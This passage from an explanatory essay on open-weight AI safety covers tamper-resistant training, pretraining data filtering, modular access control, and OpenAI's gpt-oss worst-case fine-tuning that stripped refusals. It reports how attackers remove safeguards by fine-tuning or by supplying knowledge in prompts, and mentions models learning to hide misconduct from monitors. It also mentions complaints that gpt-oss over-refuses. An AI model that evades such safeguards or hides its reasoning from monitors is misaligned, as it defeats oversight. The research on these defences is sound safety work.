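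Llama 3 showed the reverse. After tampering, its post-trained models were more harmful than its base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only marginally at 3 and 8 billion. At 8 billion, both versions refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training had taught it to be a good assistant, and tampering did not remove that skill.

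Which version the developer publishes therefore makes little difference to someone willing to tamper. A developer who withholds the pretrained model for safety probably gains very little, at least with models of this size.

### A more favourable result

TAR's simulated attacks are short because it has to run new ones for every adjustment of the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. The developer runs one long simulated attack, records the total change δ, and reuses it for up to 1,000 adjustments before running another. Each adjustment reduces

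α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

L measures how badly the model reproduces safe answers to harmful prompts. The first term is L for the attacked model and the second is L for the model as released. The team set α to 0.5 so that the two terms count equally. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the team ran the attacks and the adjustments in parallel.

After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PATCHER had attack success rates of 18% to 27% on three tests, compared with 39% to 59% for the same model with ordinary safety training. TAR, which the PATCHER team trained for this comparison, did worse than ordinary safety training, at 80% to 94%. PATCHER also did better than the rivals it was compared with when four other AI judges were used.

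This is a real improvement, and it supports the idea that earlier defences trained against attacks that were too weak. But PATCHER isn't yet a reliable safeguard. On Llama3-8B, the largest model tested, the rates were 56%, 26% and 56%. When the harmful examples came from a different source, the rate on one test was 71%, hardly better than the 76% for ordinary safety training. In one set of LoRA attacks, PATCHER did no better than ordinary training, and in another, more than 60% of harmful requests succeeded. The team reports these weaknesses and suggests simulating a wider range of attacks. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested PATCHER, which matters because TAR looked much stronger in its creators' tests than in later ones.

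### What partial resistance is worth

Partial resistance to tampering does little to prevent deliberate misuse of a popular model, because one person can remove the safeguard and share the result. Hardening works only if removing the safeguard takes more effort than the most determined person will make, and TamperBench broke every model with at most 40 trials per kind of attack. Hardening may help more with a specialised model that few people want to strip of its safeguards, because an attacker is less likely to find a copy that somebody else has already modified.

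The case for tamper-resistant training is stronger when the threat is accidental damage or a weak attack. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to defeat the safeguard, so it won't search for settings that do. One of the hardened Llama models, trained with a relative of circuit breaking called CRL, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, and kept its MMLU-Pro score. Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers could also benefit, because they can screen the data and limit the training. An attacker would then be restricted to something like the weakened attack that Booster withstood on Qwen3-8B.

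Hardening can also limit user choice. When the PATCHER team fine-tuned their hardened model on school mathematics, it reached 29.6% accuracy with full fine-tuning but only 16.6% to 20.0% with LoRA. They suggest that a model trained to withstand small changes to its weights may also learn less from low-rank updates. If so, it would be harder to build the compromise of a fixed minimum in the weights with adapters for everything above it, because the training that protects the minimum would make the adapters less effective. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap LoRA itself causes, so this needs a controlled test.

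The greatest danger is that a developer believes the defence works and releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. A limited defence doesn't create this danger if its makers describe it accurately, but later tests have overturned claims in this field before. Developers should use hardening to reduce accidents if the model loses little ability, and decide whether to release it as though its refusals had already been removed. If the model would be too dangerous without them, developers can keep the weights private or try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

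## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: Deep Ignorance

TAR and ordinary refusal training both try to stop people from getting at dangerous knowledge the model already has. With data filtering, the developer instead removes documents on a chosen subject before pretraining, so someone who later strips out the model's safeguards finds much less dangerous knowledge in it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out documents on biological threats.

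### The filter

O'Brien and colleagues had more than 400 million documents to sort, so they started with a method that needed little computation, a list of about 6,000 keywords. A language model had extracted the keywords from 24,453 documents on biothreats and related science. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. The others could go on to a classifier, a small model the team trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell biothreat material from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model on the filtered data.

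The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keywords caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the annealing stage, a short final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The "weak filter" added the classifier in the annealing stage only, where it cleared almost half of the documents the keywords had caught and reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The team knew the strong filter would discard a lot of harmless biology text, but preferred that to missing something dangerous.

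Deep Ignorance compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens with and without filtering. The filtered models were trained on some documents twice, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. None of them had refusal training afterwards, so in the basic comparison any protection came only from what was missing from the training data.

### A test that models could guess

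Deep Ignorance measured biothreat knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the harmless proxy test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. One multiple-choice question asks which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals in a published experiment.

A model can score well above chance on the standard version of the test without knowing the subject. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team had only enough computing power to train the unfiltered model until it passed 50%, so on the standard test a model with some knowledge would look much like one that had learned to prefer long answers.

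To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions without listed options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length. On this second set, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, although circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more.

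The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The advantage of filtering appeared when the team attacked the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

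For a deliberate attacker, 305 million tokens is a modest amount. It is about 0.06% of the models' training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run a few thousand more. They think the main obstacle is finding good text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect than a harmless proxy.

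That seems plausible, and it suggests that the people who could assemble such a collection need the model's help less than most. But as with removing refusals, only one group has to do it and share the result.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An attacker who has the right papers, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the filter without changing any weights.

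It is uncertain how much this helps the attacker. Deep Ignorance points out that a person with a search engine could find the papers without the model. A capable model could still explain a difficult paper or combine several, and this advantage probably grows as models improve.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied passages. But none of the defences the team tested, including this combination, held up when they fine-tuned the models and then gave them the passages.

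Deep Ignorance also tested teaching the model falsehoods. The researchers had another language model rewrite the biothreat documents with errors, some subtle and some absurd, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

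### Why filtering suits knowledge better than manners

The evidence suggests that deleting rude text from the training data doesn't make a model polite. Earlier studies removed toxic and harmful text and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the published models from one of these studies and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving.

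Deep Ignorance explains the difference by separating knowledge from propensities, a model's tendencies to act in certain ways. The details of how a virus behaves in a laboratory are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily work them out from the rest. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special facts, because a model can do either with ordinary words. A model may even need to know what an insult is to avoid being insulting. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits both sets of results.

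*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a method designed for propensities. Besides filtering, it rewrites harmful text, for instance as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive. The rewrites are supposed to keep the original ideas. That makes sense for teaching a model how to handle prejudice, but if the original text described how to make a pathogen more infectious, the rewrite would keep that information in the training data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies toxicity and harm in general, using 1.7-billion-parameter models, and cautions that its method would probably need more work for bioweapons or cybersecurity.

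A model doesn't seem to need knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous material. Their models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Filtering therefore can't replace alignment, but it fits well with Hartford's proposal. A developer could publish a pretrained model with no refusals, let each group add its own values, and still leave out of the training data most of what the model would need to help someone cause a pandemic. That safeguard wouldn't depend on anyone loading an adapter. Filtering would do nothing about fraud or harassment, though, because they need little specialised knowledge.

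### What biologists lose

One objection to filtering is that the same knowledge is useful for making vaccines. Because the training data is filtered before the model has any users, a vaccine researcher gets the same weakened model as a terrorist.

*Deep Ignorance* tests for this loss less thoroughly than its results on general ability might suggest. The broad knowledge test left out four biology subjects, including virology. The biology test covered only high-school and college biology, and also left out virology because it overlaps too much with the biothreat questions. These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to find unintended damage, but they mean that the finding of no observed loss doesn't cover the people with the strongest complaint.

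The filter is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it catches 98% of the targeted material, but only 44% of what it flags is on target. Removing single words or phrases instead of whole documents would discard less harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried this and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to performance in biology, a neighbouring subject. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about at chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions.

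Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They could adjust how much to remove, and found that filtering too aggressively mainly weakened the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, but they saw no significant loss at the setting they chose.

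Developers of specialised biological models have already accepted a larger trade-off. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Scientists who study those viruses would presumably have gained the most from the missing data.

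Filtering may also make models less capable in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained with enough computing power do best on unfiltered data. But it studied filters that remove low-quality text, and these remove far more variety than a filter for one dangerous subject.

### Giving the knowledge to people who need it

The best reply to the biologists is to leave the knowledge out of the released model and give vetted users separate access to it. For a company that hosts its model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database of dual-use documents that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. This relies on a filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt. The same ability weakens filtering in an open-weight model, because someone can put the missing knowledge in the prompt.

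It also reverses the design Hartford had in mind. A developer who relies on a safety adapter needs the user's cooperation. If the risky knowledge is in the add-on instead, the user has to get it from the developer, who can refuse. The default model is then safe even when the user controls the computer it runs on.

A database supplies facts but may not make a model as fluent in a subject as training would. Researchers have therefore tried to train dangerous knowledge into a removable part of the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the main technique for controlling which weights learn from each text.

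Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small set of weights, θ_forget, for the restricted subject and call the others θ_retain. In simplified form, when the model trains on a passage labelled as restricted, the update is

θ_forget ← θ_forget − η∇L, while θ_retain stays the same

L measures how badly the model predicts the passage, ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases L fastest, and η is the step size. On passages known to be harmless, the developer switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to predict those passages without them. On passages with no clear label, all the weights train as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights, θ_forget, to zero in the public version and keeps a full copy for trusted users.

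The method copes better than filtering with the inevitable mistakes in labelling. In an experiment with Spanish as the restricted subject, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the team removed the reserved weights, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once training on labelled passages has stored some Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. The method does make training on other subjects less efficient, by about 5% to 6% when the team removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

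### One model with several locks

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. They added small modules to each layer of a model for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each expanded layer computes

output = E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

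Here h is the layer's input, E_core is the shared part, and E₁ to E₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the user is allowed access to that subject and 0 if not. The four m values have 16 possible combinations, so a vaccine laboratory could have access to virology without cybersecurity.

One training run produces a model for every combination, while filtering would need a separate run for each. The main comparison covered five combinations, so filtering took five times the computation. The modular models closely matched the filtered ones on both the subjects they kept and the ones they removed. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model removed knowledge much better than filtering did. On the removed subjects, it was as good as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model was as good as one that had completed 85%.

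Roland and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters. They trained a core model on filtered data, froze it, and added an adapter for each of four restricted subjects. With one adapter attached, this worked about as well as the modules. When they attached all four at once, performance fell on every subject, whereas the modules worked well together. The researchers don't know why. This supports the earlier doubt about Hartford's plan, that adapters which work alone may interfere with one another when combined.

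The adapters were large, with about a tenth as many parameters as the layers they supplemented, and each learned from only about 40 million tokens. The team warns that LoRA may not keep up with more data. They measured only how well the models predict text, and don't know whether later instruction or safety training would weaken the separation.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods have to be in place before pretraining begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate dangerous knowledge in models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts to process each token.

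Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that the model uses most on hazardous text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts, while training on general text changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses an existing unlearning method to remove hazardous knowledge that remains.

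Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 80.8% on WMDP's biology questions with the new experts and 32.4%, not far above chance, without them. The general knowledge score fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the public version. Across the models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, so biologists would probably give up more than most users.

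Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives fine-tuning. After training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the Qwen model scored 42.8% on the biology questions, while a comparison model treated with the unlearning method RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the test favoured REX because the team fine-tuned it with the hazardous experts attached, so that those experts could absorb any relevant learning, and then removed them again. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't include those experts. Even in this favourable test, another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

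A cheaper alternative leaves the knowledge in the model and puts a password on it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model answers hazardous questions only when a special marker comes before its reply, and refuses otherwise. On a hosted service, only the company's software can add the marker. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can add it too, so the method can't protect an open-weight model.

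Removable parts have a similar weakness if they leave the developer's servers. A module or adapter is a file, and a vetted laboratory that receives one can lose it or pass it on. Once it is public, anyone with the base model can use it, and the developer can't recall it. It is probably safest to publish the model without the module and let trusted users use the full version through a hosted service.

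### How much relearning it takes

The amount of protection varies enormously between experiments, so it is hard to generalize. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by also training the model, at regular intervals, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents, with medicine as the restricted subject. The table compares their largest model with the Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, showing how many tokens of fine-tuning on the restricted subject each needed to predict text as well as an unfiltered model.

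| Safeguard | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering plus active suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

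Undoing active suppression took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but the total is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

The gap between the columns may exist partly because Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that helped the attacker most. Their filter removed a fifth of all the text, but a model could still learn some medicine from the rest, so the models may have needed little more than practice with the style of medical papers. On medical exam questions, which depend less on style, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one until the end of a longer attack. The ability to predict text about a subject is easier to restore than knowledge of the subject, and *Deep Ignorance* is more convincing partly because it tested knowledge.

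### Larger models

In two studies, filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering out words and phrases left the model as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less. Roland and colleagues saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes.

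A direct replication of *Deep Ignorance* on a leading model would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is the Anthropic study, which used a "medium" model of undisclosed size. Filtering lowered its score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin above chance, but that margin was small to begin with. Chen and colleagues left tests of fine-tuning for later work.

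Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that little research of this kind is public because most academic and non-profit groups can't afford it (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Companies can, but she called them "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive and copyright reasons. Several have mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked at these statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the company had removed or how it had checked that the filter worked.

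## OpenAI's gpt-oss release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip, and the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 GB of memory. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier that year, after the success of DeepSeek's models, chief executive Sam Altman had admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In July he still wanted more safety tests before the release, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

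OpenAI trained refusals into the gpt-oss weights, but when it decided whether to publish the weights, it assumed that someone would remove the refusals. It described in unusual detail how it made that decision.

### What OpenAI built into the weights

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused filters it had made for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. In post-training it used "deliberative alignment", which teaches a reasoning model the company's safety policies so that it can think about them before it answers.

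OpenAI also trained the models to give priority first to instructions from whoever runs the model, then to those from the application's developer, and then to those from the user. This lets a business add rules that its customers can't simply override.

By default, gpt-oss-120b was about as safe as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. In a set of difficult, realistic conversations, it avoided unsafe answers 81.7% of the time on violent wrongdoing and 69.2% of the time on non-violent wrongdoing, compared with 84.5% and 65.8% for o4-mini. It was worse at following the order of priority among instructions. In tests where users tried to extract the operator's hidden instructions, gpt-oss-120b passed 83.2% and o4-mini 99.3%. A business that relies on written instructions to restrict gpt-oss therefore gets weaker protection than it would with o4-mini.

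OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning that the gpt-oss models write out before they answer, so that developers could monitor it for signs of misconduct. Its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. As a result of this choice, the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's own policies, and developers have to filter it before they show it to anyone.

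OpenAI did not publish the pretrained versions of gpt-oss. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Nathan Lambert called this a substantial loss for researchers and urged the company to accept more risk by releasing models that are easier to modify. Within two weeks, VentureBeat (2025) reported that an outside researcher had used a small LoRA adapter to make gpt-oss-20b behave much like a pretrained model, "with some error". The adapter recovered the behaviour but not the original weights, so researchers studying the effects of pretraining still lack them. However, withholding the weights did little to keep an unaligned version out of circulation.

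### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Lambert had expected OpenAI to publish a paper on how to stop people from training the safety out of a released model. Instead, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people can do so. It criticises earlier releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the model refuses unsafe requests, because this tests only the version the developer released and a determined attacker will use a modified one.

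In OpenAI's own tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about planning and producing a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the expert benchmark of roughly 20%. A developer who looked only at the first score might have concluded that the model contained no useful information.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Zvi Mowshowitz cites estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the computing for gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The attacker's minimum budget is about 12% to 24% of that, which seems suitably generous for a worst-case test.

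The team first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the other risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI kept the resulting models private.

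OpenAI compared the results with the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The main closed model it used for comparison was o3, which it had already judged below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version.

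### Biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The open-weight rivals were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above | about equal to Kimi K2 |
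| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

Most of the benchmarks are demanding. On the unpublished procedures, the 80th-percentile score among 12 specialists, all with doctorates and laboratory experience, was 36.4%. On the multiple-choice test, experts score 80% when they pool their answers, and every model beat the 63% scored by an individual at the 80th percentile.

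The model was good at answering written questions but much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters because a novice with the right instructions will still make mistakes in the lab. OpenAI used extra training data aimed at this problem, but the model still fell short of the experts.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser, neither of which adds much knowledge to the weights. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help. An ordinary copy with refusals removed and a search tool might therefore get fairly close to OpenAI's worst case, which makes the result more relevant to attackers who don't have a million dollars.

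SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

The data filter had no obvious effect on these scores. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. The cut was far milder than the near-total removal in Deep Ignorance, so this result isn't strong evidence against filtering. Wallace and colleagues thought that restoring the missing biology data might not quickly help an attacker, but they didn't try it, and they list this omission among the ways their test could have underestimated the danger.

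### Cybersecurity

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into software to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level challenges, the extra training produced a small gain that could have been chance, and the model scored about 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used five simulated networks, where an attacker has to link several steps together. Every model scored 0% without hints.

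Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The model failed because it misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

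These are general skills, and developers try to improve them with every new model. The cybersecurity result was therefore a reason to be relaxed about gpt-oss in August 2025, but it is a poor guide to models released later.

### How outsiders judged the test

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. The company also asked the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent.

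One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to measure what an attacker can do with open and closed models together, using one where the other refuses. OpenAI replied that the calculation would show little because closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but the risk remains unmeasured. An attacker could take the innocent-looking parts of a project to a better closed model and use gpt-oss for the rest.

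Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were favourable, with reservations. Steven Adler praised OpenAI for doing the fine-tuning and for publishing which advice it had rejected. He also pointed out that the company had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models and had quietly dropped the promise. David Manheim thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

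A one-in-four chance of having missed the threshold is high for an irreversible decision. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Their training sets were small, their tool-use software was simple, some results had margins of error several points wide, and most of the questions were harmless proxies. OpenAI also evaluated its own model and had commercial reasons to release it. Outside reviewers could criticise the method but did not decide whether to release the model.

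Mowshowitz approved of the rule OpenAI used, provided that a bad result really would have stopped the release. But he thought the release was a huge mistake, mainly because competitors could train their own models on gpt-oss's reasoning. He also relayed complaints that the models refused too much, including one from a user who couldn't get gpt-oss to confirm that he was typing the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise".

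### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second defence of the release was that it changed very little. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This is the marginal-risk argument, which judges a release by what it adds to the models people can already download. In its simplest form,

added harm ≈ h × t

Here h is the extra harm per month from making the new capability freely available, and t is the number of months before someone else would have released an equally capable model. If an equivalent model is already out, t is zero, and withholding the new one prevents no harm.

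The argument is sound within limits, but its conclusion depends on which models competitors release. When OpenAI began testing, its main open-weight comparison was R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat in SecureBio's tests. Partway through testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art, so its measured marginal risk had fallen within weeks even though the model had not changed.

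OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but didn't do the same for the three rival models, which biased the comparison towards caution. The scores therefore probably understate the rivals' worst cases and overstate how much gpt-oss added. The unequal treatment also means that nobody established how dangerous the rivals were. A rival that should never have been released would still have counted in favour of releasing gpt-oss.

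Lambert goes further in Interconnects and writes that Meta and the Chinese developers had shown OpenAI "that there was no risk here". OpenAI's tests are evidence that gpt-oss added little to the models already available. That could be true even if those models were doing harm, so the tests don't support Lambert's claim.

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than five points, and six developers in turn each release a model three points better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model didn't significantly advance the frontier, yet the sixth model is 18 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint. Under OpenAI's rule, only a fixed threshold such as High would stop the sequence.

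Models with equal test scores can pose different risks. Many more people can run gpt-oss-120b privately than Kimi K2, because gpt-oss-120b runs on one GPU, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. A closed model as capable as gpt-oss is less useful to an attacker, because the company that hosts it can notice the misuse and close the account.

### How far behind are open models?

How long this reasoning holds depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. NPR cited a 2026 estimate that put the lag at less than a year. If a company is deciding whether to publish its best model, an open equivalent will probably arrive within months anyway. It also means that anyone will soon be able to download a model that can do what closed models do now, with the refusals removed.

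OpenAI treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, they would have been due to reach the same level by about July 2026. This date is rough, because the estimated gap is for general ability, and biology could lag behind or run ahead. But it suggests that the reassuring result for gpt-oss would soon stop applying to new open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued, even small open-weight models could reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model towards certain tasks. TamperBench's results suggest that those methods aren't ready.

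OpenAI's testing method therefore matters more than its conclusion. General assurances about safety testing, like those from Google and the person close to Meta, deserve little weight if the company tested only the version it meant to release, and much more if it also tested the model after removing its refusals and training it to cause harm.

### A safety policy that the operator writes

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes a different kind of safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss retrained to classify text. Each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message or a chatbot's answer, and gives a verdict and its reasoning. The business using the model writes the policy and decides what to do with the verdict. For example, a gaming forum could look for posts about cheating, and a shopping site could look for fake reviews.

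An ordinary safety classifier infers its rule from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer has to retrain it if the rule changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a business can change the rule by editing the written policy that the model is given. OpenAI developed this approach for its own products, and in some recent launches it used as much as 16% of total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

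The headline accuracy looks poor. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of an internal test right and the smaller one 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models got about 32%, the much larger GPT-5 got 43.2%, and OpenAI's private version of the tool got 52.2%. The test is a harsh one, though. Each piece of content comes with several policies, and the model gets credit only if it is right about all of them. If it judges each policy correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, its accuracy over n policies is

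accuracy = qⁿ

OpenAI doesn't give n, the number of policies. With five policies, a score of 46.3% would mean that the model applied each one correctly about 86% of the time, and with ten, about 93%. That could be good enough for sorting forum posts, where a person can check the doubtful cases, but it would be a weak safeguard against requests for help with a weapon.

The results were similar on two public tests scored by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the bad content and most of what it flags is bad. The larger model scored 82.9% on one, ahead of GPT-5's 79.8%, and 79.3% on the other, behind GPT-5's 81.0%. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that running gpt-oss-safeguard on all content is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Internally, OpenAI often uses small, fast classifiers to choose which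 content to examine more closely.

This is probably the nearest OpenAI has come to Hartford's composable alignment. A religious forum and a gaming site can apply quite different rules to the same underlying model without collecting thousands of human judgements or training an adapter. The policy is also easier to inspect than an adapter, since anyone at the business can read it and challenge it. However, a classifier can't improve the model's answers. It can block a reply that breaks a publisher's rule about alcohol, but it won't make the model set the scene in a juice bar instead.

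Like a safety adapter, the adjustable policy doesn't stop someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b from misusing it. OpenAI seems to have expected this, because it trained its own refusals into the weights and offered the adjustable policy to businesses that want one.

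## Stable Diffusion and its community-made adapters

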